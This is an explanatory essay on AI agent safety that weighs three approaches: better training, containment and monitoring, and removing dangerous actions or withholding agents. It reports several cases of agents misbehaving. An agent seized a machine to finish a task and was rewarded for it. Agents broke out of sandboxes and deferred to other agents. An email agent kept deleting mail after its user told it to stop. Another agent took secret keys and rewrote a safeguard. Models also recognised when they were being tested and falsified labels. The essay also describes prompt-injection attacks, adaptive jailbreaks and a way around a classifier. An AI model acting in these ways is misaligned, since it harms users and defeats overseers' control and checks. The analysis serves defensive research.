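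OpenAI's monitoring uses a similar arrangement. Detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that need more. False alarms still occur, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the checks may interrupt legitimate work, particularly during long agent runs.

### Training a model to stop

Neither ranking nor input screening helps much when the agent breaks a rule to finish a task its user actually set. Training can even encourage this. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time, through an interface that couldn't set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training process checked the result and rewarded it, which made similar behaviour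 more likely.

One remedy is to grade how the agent did the task as well as whether it finished. An agent can then earn a reward for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember made them follow their instructions for longer.

OpenAI tested how its Astra model responded when auto-review refused an action. Astra could stop or look for a safer method, but it failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weakness in the settings to avoid review. It never tried to get round the review. In another test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted these systems in 56 percent of tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

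These tests measure attempts directly, so they are good evidence that a developer can change how often a model tries to break out. But OpenAI designed the bait test after the Hugging Face incident, and Astra might behave differently in a situation nobody thought to test.

### OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a plan that combined both approaches. On the security side, it promised stronger sandboxes, tighter network limits, wider monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a run. On the alignment side, it chose three behaviours that had contributed to the incident:

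- **Refusing to give up.** Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they turned to riskier methods. New training rewards them for asking for clarification or stopping.
- **Trusting other agents.** Some agents dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead. OpenAI is building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.
- **Drifting from the task.** Further exercises tempt an agent with new tools, exposed passwords or persuasive fellow agents, and teach it to stay within its original permissions.

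The technical report describes adding safety examples to the earliest stage of training and setting thresholds for intervening if a model starts to misbehave during a run. OpenAI will also test the alignment of models it does not plan to release, since an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the incident.

Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the three, METR's Ajeya Cotra, called a focus solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that even if a company strengthens its sandboxes, its agents will be much more capable in six months and will search for new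 holes if they have the same motivations. Cotra wants shared, enforced standards so that developers stop producing models that are motivated to cheat.

The incident is good evidence against relying on the sandbox OpenAI had. But OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so an outside safeguard might have stopped the agents without any change to their training. OpenAI still says that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase, and it wants future models never to trigger them.

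### A low rate and a determined attacker

Advocates of containment reply that even a very low failure rate produces failures over enough tasks, and that attackers do not choose messages at random. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 possible attack messages works on a model. Someone sending them at random would need about 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who revises promising messages, as Guo and colleagues' attacking model does, may need far fewer, and can then reuse the message that worked. Until somebody fixes the weakness, the model's failure rate against that message is close to 100 percent.

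A developer also cannot be sure how low its failure rate is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and says that each has shortcomings. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says it is difficult to make the safety argument for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

Supporters of prevention can answer that limits have gaps too. Once someone finds a forgotten permission or an unknown software flaw, they can also exploit it every time, and OpenAI warns in its technical report against assuming that any single control is fully robust. Fewer attempts give an agent fewer chances to find such a gap, just as an email agent that obeys fewer malicious emails leaks less data past the same mail rule.

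This rejoinder is most convincing when the agent itself would be searching for weaknesses, because training may stop it from searching as well as prevent the individual failure. It is weaker against outside attackers. A developer can fix many weaknesses before release, but attackers can keep looking for others afterwards, and training the model doesn't make them less motivated.

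## The case for removing the dangerous action or withholding the agent

Better training does not prevent every failure, and stopping the agent or restoring a backup comes too late for some kinds of harm. If an agent leaks a patient's medical history, neither its low failure rate nor a quick shutdown helps that patient. Some researchers and agencies conclude that an agent should be unable to take actions that are irreversible and whose consequences the company could not accept. If a job requires such an action, a person or an ordinary program should take that step or do the whole job.

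### Harm that only looks reversible

The argument concerns irreversible actions, which aren't always easy to identify. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state from the changes it makes in the world. An operator can always reset the agent by cutting back the text it is working from. Changes in the world are harder to undo, and the paper's definition of irreversible actions includes those that could be reversed only at a prohibitive cost. By that definition, sending 10,000 wrongly addressed parcels may be irreversible, even though a courier could in theory retrieve them all.

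*Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives examples of actions that cannot be cleanly undone. People who have read a public message still know what it said after it is deleted. Restoring an old copy of a file undoes the agent's edit, but can also erase a colleague's later work. The paper sorts actions into five classes by the recovery method the agent's operators have declared, and its software requires approval before allowing actions in three of them. The software does not make the backups, so the classes are reliable only if the operators have arranged the recovery they declared.

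Deleted files, a common example of reversible harm, may not always be recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, along with months of work.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, but relies on human approval before irreversible actions that reach outside the company's systems, such as sending an email. Research on undoing such effects is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included one that reverses a payment or another outside effect. The survey covers research, not banks' procedures for recalling payments, but a company should not assume that the agent it buys can undo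 its actions.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible step early in a task can also ruin the rest of the task. If an agent organising an office move cancels the old lease and then finds that the new building is unavailable, it can no longer correct its plan by keeping the old office.

### A limit that review and repair cannot meet

Nagaraj and Lee turn the case for removal into a theorem. They begin with the capital that banks hold against bad loans. Capital works because money can replace lost money. Nothing does the same for an agent's irreversible harm, they argue, since no reserve fund can make leaked data secret again. A company therefore has to change what the agent can do or what happens when it tries. The model has three levers for this:

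- Review, which catches and blocks harmful actions.
- Reversibility and blast-radius limits, which reduce the harm from actions that get through.
- Structural prevention, which makes a class of catastrophic actions impossible.

The company sets a limit on its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In the model, enough review or reversibility can bring recoverable losses close to zero, but only structural prevention affects irreversible catastrophes. Review and reversibility therefore cannot bring the expected shortfall below the level that catastrophes alone produce. If that level is above the limit, the company needs structural prevention.

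Nagaraj and Lee also give a quick test. Review and repair cannot meet the limit if

$$\theta \times \min\left(1, \frac{p^*}{1-\tau}\right) > B$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ is the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe.
- $p^*$ is the chance of a catastrophe in one session, under the worst of the attack scenarios that the company plans for.
- $\tau$ marks where the worst cases begin. At $\tau = 0.99$, they are the worst 1 percent of sessions.
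- $B$ is the highest expected shortfall that the company will accept.

Suppose a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in 1 session in 1,000, and the company will accept an expected shortfall of up to $2,500 over the worst 1 percent of sessions. Catastrophes then make up a tenth of those worst sessions (0.001/0.01 = 0.1). Even if the other nine-tenths cost nothing, the average loss is at least 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000, twice the limit, so the company needs structural prevention. The "min" covers the case where catastrophes happen in more than 1 percent of sessions. They then fill the whole tail, and the average loss is at least $50,000.

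With the same $50,000 loss and $2,500 limit, prevention is necessary under the test whenever catastrophes happen in more than 1 session in 2,000. Nagaraj and Lee use a probability of about 0.0059, which gives a minimum expected shortfall of $29,708. The lowest they could reach in simulation without prevention was $147,979, because a typical catastrophe cost $80,000 and some cost much more. Prevention had the highest unit cost of the three levers, but the cheapest plan that met all their limits still made about 99 percent of the catastrophic class impossible.

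A test result above the limit rules out review and repair, but they may still be inadequate when the result is below it, since real catastrophes may do far more damage than the minimum. A designer can apply the test before anyone has written the agent's code, but it requires an estimate of $p^*$, and few companies have enough data on rare disasters to make one.

In the separate simulation of a customer-service agent, the probability that an irreversible transfer got past review was 0.00066 per session, or about 660 catastrophes in a million sessions. That was within the simulated company's tolerance of 1 in 1,000, which would have allowed 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a per-session tolerance is not a meaningful safeguard for a busy agent. All of these parameters are illustrative.

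### When a reviewer can stop the action

The theorem depends entirely on the assumption that review and blast-radius limits cannot affect the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this is a claim about how a particular system works, not a universal law. Their simulation departs from this assumption, because its reviewer blocks 90 percent of the harmful actions that reach review, including irreversible transfers.

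Whether the assumption holds depends largely on timing. An auditor who reads the logs the next morning cannot stop a transfer that left the night before. A monitor that watches the agent live cannot stop it either if the transfer completes the moment the agent requests it. But if the bank holds each payment until a manager has signed it, the manager can stop a bad one, and the assumption is false.

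If reviewers block a share *q* of catastrophic actions, the minimum in the test is multiplied by (1 − *q*). In the $5,000 example, a manager who blocks 90 percent of them lowers it to $500, well below the limit, so the test no longer requires prevention. With Nagaraj and Lee's probability, the same manager lowers it from $29,708 to $2,971, which is still too high. Starting from the simulated $147,979 instead of the minimum, the manager would have to block more than 98 percent to get below the limit. Approval can therefore replace removal in some systems, but large and fairly frequent catastrophes require extremely reliable approval, which tired reviewers don't provide.

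The 660 missed transfers fail the test too. Their probability of 0.00066 gives a minimum of $3,300, so the conclusion still holds in that example, even though review covers the irreversible action.

In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee make a similar argument about time. If irreversible actions happen at random at a rate Λ per year and complete instantly, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

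$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$$

If an action takes effect instantly and incidents occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, the chance of at least one incident in ten years is about 9.5 percent, however many monitors the company adds. Monitoring becomes worth paying for when the action takes longer to complete than the company takes to notice and react, as with a bank transfer that waits two days.

An approval step also has to exist outside the model. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email account and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait was apparently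 lost when the system compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, until she had run to her computer.

Yue's rule was an instruction to the model, so it failed when the model lost track of it. A mail server that blocked deletions without her confirmation would have enforced the rule even then. Giving the agent read-only access would have been simpler still, and it would have been enough for this task, because the agent only had to read the mail to make suggestions. Yue could then have deleted the messages herself.

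### What Nagaraj and Lee mean by prevention

A cap on transfers raises a different problem for the theorem, which implies that ordinary blast-radius limits like this one cannot help. Suppose the company's bank refuses to let the agent send more than $2,500 in total during a session. No session can then lose more than $2,500 through transfers, so the expected shortfall from transfers cannot exceed $2,500 either, however likely an attack is.

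Nagaraj and Lee count hard caps as prevention, such as a trading desk's gateway that rejects any order above a set size. They also count settlement delays, confirmation steps and a hospital rule that a person must sign off urgent decisions. Their clearest example of prevention is a permission that the agent cannot hold, and it appears under the heading "Containment-by-design". Security engineers would also call most of these measures containment, because they limit what happens after the agent has gone wrong.

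| Measure | Nagaraj and Lee's term | What security engineers often call it | How harm can still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no permission to pay | Prevention | Containment, least privilege | Through another route to the money |
| The bank rejects payments above a cap | Prevention | Containment | Up to the cap |
| Payments wait two days | Prevention | Containment | If nobody checks in time |
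| A manager must sign each payment | Prevention | Human approval | If the manager signs a bad one |
| A reviewer checks payments afterwards | Review | Monitoring | Before the check |

The measures in the table prevent money from leaving for good, although they do not make the agent attempt fewer bad payments. The claim that "only prevention works against irreversible harm" therefore does not support spending on better training instead of limits.

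The theorem is arguably close to circular, because if every measure that can affect an irreversible action counts as prevention, then by definition nothing else can affect one. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the calculation is still useful. A company that plans to rely on audits, alerts and backups can use it to find out, before buying any of them, that the plan will exceed the company's own limit by a factor of two, or of twelve.

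Caps also work better for some harms than others. A company can cap financial losses, but it is hard to see how it could cap the harm from a leaked medical history, except by keeping the history away from the agent. A per-session cap also doesn't limit the total loss. If the cap is $2,500, an attacker who controls 1,000 sessions could still take $2.5 million.

### Taking the action away

Of the measures in the table, only withholding the permission removes the hazard completely. A cap removes the hazard above a certain size. Delays and required signatures leave the agent able to take the action, but give someone a chance to intervene. Chemical engineers also apply the principle of hazard removal when they make a plant inherently safer by designing it to run without a dangerous substance.

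Many jobs can be done without the dangerous action. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. Its permissions allow both, so it does both, and the evidence in the logs is lost. Installing patches doesn't require access to those logs, and without that access the agent could not have changed them, even if it had judged the request reasonable.

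Nagaraj and Lee describe several ways to remove a hazard. A company can take away a coding agent's passwords for the live system and make the files there read-only. It can strip sensitive details from a customer's record before a customer-service agent sees it, so the agent cannot leak them. Or it can handle the irreversible step through a separate process that involves no agent and has its own authorisation. For example, the agent might prepare a list of refunds, which an ordinary payment system issues after an employee approves the list.

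Removal can also be temporary. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger search its customer database, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to search it either. The agent could regain access for a task that involves only trusted material. The rule is simple but strict. An agent that answers a customer's complaint has to look up the customer's orders while reading it, so the company would have to give the agent access to only that customer's orders.

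The strongest argument for removing a dangerous action rather than monitoring it is that removal lasts. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of an arms race between attackers and defenders, a monitor loses value as attackers improve, so the company has to keep paying to renew it. An action the agent cannot perform stays impossible however clever the attacker or the agent becomes. Removal therefore addresses the worry that each new generation of agents will find new ways around a sandbox, at least for the removed action.

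A company that removes a dangerous action may leave the agent other ways to cause the same harm. Taking away an agent's delete tool achieves little if the agent can still run commands on the server. An agent with no email account may be able to send the same data by typing it into a form on a website. In Nagaraj and Lee's arms-race model, growing capability can also open up new dangerous actions over time. A company therefore has to look for other routes to the same harm, and look again whenever it connects a new tool or upgrades the model. That is still easier than predicting everything an attacker might write in an email, because the list of tools is finite and the company controls it.

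### Keeping the agent out of the job

Some jobs consist mainly of the dangerous action. An agent cannot settle large payments on its own authority without the power to send them, so if the company can neither accept nor reduce the risk, its remaining choice is not to use the agent. David C similarly advises that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This advice sets no general threshold, so a hospital and a games company could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

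Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners goes further, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It recommends controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. It also suggests considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process altogether. For example, an organisation could stop producing a weekly report that nobody reads instead of automating it.

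The agencies recommend starting with limited access and autonomy, widening both as evaluations justify it, and cutting them back after failures, which is well short of a ban. Their restriction is harder to apply than it sounds, because the risk depends on the agent's access as well as its task. For example, an agent that summarises a finance director's mail has a low-risk task but reads bank details and confidential plans.

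Waiting has a clear advantage over deploying because a company can usually reverse it. A company that holds an agent back this year can deploy one next year, with better models and more evidence, but it cannot undo a leak of its customer database. The argument is weaker where the delay itself does lasting damage, for instance if a patient goes without a diagnosis. Waiting also teaches a company little about how an agent would behave in its own systems, and a small trial with harmless permissions can teach it a good deal more.

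### The risks of the alternative

Refusing to use an agent does not bring the risk to zero, because somebody still has to do the work, and clerks also pay false invoices. As Kaplan and Garrick point out, the alternative needs its own risk analysis.

The arithmetic in Nagaraj and Lee's test isn't specific to AI, so a company can also apply the test to its current arrangements. In an invented example, a company that could irreversibly lose €10 million by paying a fraudster compares three ways of handling payments. If the agent prepares payments and a clerk sends them, the loss is twice as likely as when the clerk works alone, because the clerk sometimes trusts a bad draft.

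| Who does the work | Saving a year | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Saving minus expected loss | Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk only | €0 | 0.1% | €10,000 | −€10,000 | €1 million |
| Agent prepares, clerk sends | €80,000 | 0.2% | €20,000 | €60,000 | €2 million |
| Agent prepares and sends | €100,000 | 0.5% | €50,000 | €50,000 | €5 million |

On average, not using the agent at all is the worst choice, and using it without letting it send payments is the best. But if the clerk's involvement reduced the saving to less than €70,000, letting the agent send payments would be better on average.

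A limit on expected shortfall can change the company's choice. A limit of €2.5 million rules out the agent that sends payments, and a limit of €1.5 million rules out the agent altogether. A limit of €500,000 rules out the clerk as well, so the company needs a safeguard that also works on people, such as a cap on every payment. If the company applied this last limit only to the agent, it would keep a clerk who also breaches it.

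A company can also use ordinary software instead of an agent. Instructions hidden in an invoice can't affect a program that only checks whether the supplier, amount and order number match before paying, because it doesn't interpret the text. But such a program can't process a badly scanned letter, and a mistake in its rules can cause the same error thousands of times. A company can combine the two by having the agent read the letter and fill in the fields, while the program decides whether to pay. A hidden instruction could still make the agent fill in a field incorrectly, but the program would pay only if the false entries matched a real order.

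The benefits a company gives up are harder to count than the losses it avoids. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), a factsheet on agents in finance, suggests that well-governed agents could give more people good financial advice and strengthen defences against fraud, while neglected ones could magnify harm to consumers and create new risks for the whole financial system. It does not estimate the size of any of these effects. Some of the benefits do not require dangerous powers. A bank could let an agent flag suspicious payments without letting it send any, and an employee could release legitimate payments flagged by mistake.

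The people who make a cautious decision are often not the ones who lose from it. A bank that withholds an advice agent avoids blame for bad advice, but a customer who cannot afford a human adviser gets no advice, and no incident report records that loss. A company can also keep the savings from deploying an agent while its customers suffer when the agent leaks their data. A company that counts only its own gains and losses can therefore withhold an agent whose benefits outweigh its harms, or deploy one whose harms are greater.

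## How low the failure rate can go

Supporters of the three positions could accept the same arithmetic and still disagree, because they make different assumptions about how low an agent's failure rate can go, whether containment holds against a capable agent or attacker, and how much of the possible harm is irreversible. The failure rate matters most to those who want to put the main effort into the model. If it can fall far enough, the drawbacks of tight limits may outweigh their benefits. Otherwise, a company has to rely on its limits or take powers away from the agent.

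Published failure rates mostly count what the agent attempts, so a safeguard outside the model could still stop some of the harm.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

A defence can do very well against a list of known attacks and still be easy to break. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden help from the model.

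In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes hostile messages, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the scores to produce a better batch. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats trusted text, or adds a protective instruction | Over 95% against all three |
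| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to resist a collection of examples | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | A separate model flags suspicious text | Over 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Hidden checks | Runs a secret test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% against one, every case against the other |

Only 2 percent of a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against one of the trained models, but the adaptive search succeeded against it 96 percent of the time. On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human figure reflects the combined efforts of hundreds of people rather than what one criminal could do.

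Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. They did not test any design like CaMeL, which restricts what hostile text can influence. Their results are strong evidence against trusting fixed tests but weaker evidence about the best possible defence. They note that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when new attacks were generated during it, which is closer to how leading developers now train their agents.

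The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has persisted. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested leading models against jailbreaks and found that fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2 percent of roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise the prompt after a refusal, and they usually succeeded on the first or second revision.

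### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker who can send one email and an attacker who can send two hundred face different odds, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Developers publish such rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. The figures for 2026 vary enormously:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
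| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks from public contests | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks from public contests | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.21% |

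The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on the model's February system card. The Fable 5 figure comes from a summary by Digital Applied (2026), which also gives 2.09 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. The other figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 86 percent after ten attempts and nearly 100 percent after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts help less in those. The danger here is far above the single-attempt rate but below what the formula for repeated tasks would give, because that formula assumes independence.

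The contest attacks come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan turned them into a benchmark by removing duplicates and keeping 1,804 attacks that transferred well from one model to another. These cover 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as stolen data or an unintended payment. OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks.

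Skilled humans wrote these attacks, but the benchmark replays them without adapting them to the new model. Anthropic points out that models targeted in the contests usually do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to those models. A model released after the contests has an advantage that may shrink once attackers have had time to study it.

Failure rates also don't fall steadily. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable setbacks. Yet Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both can be true, because a model can improve against one collection of attacks and get worse against another. For the same reason, a zero on several benchmarks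 is not very reassuring. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only known one on which any attack has worked against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Harmful errors without an attacker

Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. To estimate how often, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one with simulated tools. An AI monitor then looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 for Astra, about 1 for every 1,600 tasks, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

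In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard so that it could release code from an unreviewed branch. A company whose agents did 10,000 such tasks a year would expect about six actions of this kind, with no attacker involved. Most would probably do little damage, but an agent that takes keys without permission can eventually take one that allows serious damage.

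Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, working around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. That rate is lower than OpenAI's, but a completion is a single response, and a long task may need a hundred of them. At exactly 1 in 10,000 per response, about 1 percent of such tasks would include a workaround. The figure also excludes any workarounds the monitoring missed.

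Failure rates are higher in harder tests. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.0 percent of runs, compared with 8.0 percent for Sol. Both models had instructions about when to ask the user first. In another test, which put up barriers such as an "access denied" error, Astra looked for a way round them 19 percent of the time, down from 64 percent for Sol.

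A failure rate can depend as much on the wording of the task as on the model. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Nobody can therefore state a model's failure rate without describing the task, the instructions and the people who might interfere.

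### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which *p* would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

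$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The second row corresponds to a real test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra 20,000 times on a data-labelling task whose instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, and found no falsified labels. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs.

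The company in the earlier example, whose agent did 10,000 tasks a year, needed a failure rate of about one in a million. Showing that directly takes three million tests without a failure. If each test cost ten cents, an invented price, the full set would cost $300,000, and the company or its supplier would have to repeat it for each new version of the model. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million.

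Even if a developer built an agent that failed once in ten million tasks, the developer would struggle to prove this by testing alone. Buyers would have to rely partly on an argument about how the agent works.

### When tests don't resemble use

The bound also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the agent will meet, but attackers have a strong incentive to use inputs unlike the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode in which a classifier replaces human approval. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that a firm hired by Anthropic tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Opus 5 in this mode, and none succeeded. If those 720 runs were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.4 percent. But repeats of one scenario are not really independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives a bound of about 4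 percent.

wunderwuzzi, a security researcher, then built an attack aimed at this particular system. It succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small number of trials. There was nothing wrong with the arithmetic behind the bound. It described attacks like the ones in the test, and the new attack wasn't like them. More tests of the same kind would have lowered the bound without making the agent any safer from this attack.

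Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing cannot prove any defence robust. At best, it can show that testers tried as hard as they could to break the defence and failed. A serious attempt by skilled people who know how the defence works is better evidence than a million replays of old attacks, but it does not give an upper bound on the failure rate like 3/*n*.

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes similar trouble. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and never fails those. Only the remaining tests reveal anything, so the bound becomes

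$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}$$

If the model recognises half the tests, the upper bound on its failure rate doubles. If it recognises 99 percent of them, the developer needs a hundred times as many tests to reach the same bound, and if it recognises them all, a clean record sets no bound on failures in real use. These figures are too optimistic if the model is best at recognising tests of dangerous situations, which tend to look the most contrived.

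Current models recognise many tests. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples at its highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way. For Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2, researchers looked at the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, the researchers connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made. It complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

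When OpenAI excluded the simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer overall. Astra's improvement over Sol therefore doesn't seem to come from recognizing the test, unless it did so without saying so.

### What the impossibility results cover

Some researchers have tried to prove that the failure rate cannot reach zero at all. Their theorems are narrower than their titles suggest.

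*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It proves that no wrapper can at once be continuous (giving similar prompts similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every unsafe prompt safe. If prompts lay on a line from 0 to 10, with everything below 5 safe, the wrapper would have to leave 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it would also have to leave 5 unchanged, and 5 is not safe. Under further assumptions about how quickly harm rises beyond that point, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

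That region can be extremely small, so the theorem is compatible with a very low failure rate. The theorem also doesn't apply to some defences, such as a filter that abruptly blocks everything from 5 upwards, which isn't continuous, or a cautious wrapper, which could also alter some harmless prompts. The proof doesn't cover changes to the model itself or limits on its tools.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a more troubling argument about agents. An agent might receive an email saying that a supplier's bank details have changed, which could come from the supplier or from a criminal. If the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases, any fixed rule will make it pay the new account in both cases or in neither. It therefore cannot block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

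This applies to any decision-maker, including a human clerk with only the email to go on, but it does not set a minimum failure rate. If 10 of 1,000 such requests are forged, an agent that accepts them all makes 10 false payments, and one that refuses them all makes none but leaves 990 real suppliers unpaid. The agent can avoid this choice by checking requests, for instance through a phone number already on file. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* says its theorem doesn't establish whether indistinguishable cases will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify, but predicts that they will become more common as agents gain autonomy. That prediction seems plausible for an agent that deals with strangers, but much less so for one that deals with forty known suppliers.

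*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), by contrast, proves that a simple rule prevents breaches for a defined class of attacks. The rule permanently removes the tools an attacker could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted material. The paper compares the agent with a reference agent, and a leak counts as a breach only if it was injected and the reference agent could not have produced it. Within that class of attacks, the guarantee holds whatever the model does, and the proof-checking program Isabelle has verified it.

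The event here is a leak rather than an agent failure. The model may be completely fooled, but it no longer has the tool it would need to leak anything. The guarantee covers only injections that each trigger one tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't extend to an untrusted planner, to tools whose replies depend on the call, or to a model that uses a secret to decide when to obey. Like the rule David C repeats, this one may take away tools that an agent handling complaints needs.

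### A law, a present limit or a price

No known law sets a specific minimum for an agent's failure rate. The closest principle is that an agent acting on claims it cannot check will sometimes act on a false one, but that could happen one time in ten or one time in ten million.

The current limit on failure rates may not be permanent. Fogel, the OWASP contributor in Poireault's report, describes the problem as unsolved "until" models and the software around them can enforce firm boundaries between sources of instructions, which implies that they might one day do so. Training has already lowered the failure rate per attempt on OpenAI's automated test of planted instructions, from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent with Astra.

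For a company choosing an agent now, how low the failure rate can go depends mostly on how much usefulness the company will give up. It can eliminate some kinds of leak by removing tools, and it can stop more false requests by refusing or checking more genuine ones. If it still wants an agent that can read strangers' messages and act on them, it has to accept some failures. Better models reduce these failures, so a company that found the rate too high in 2025 should reassess it.

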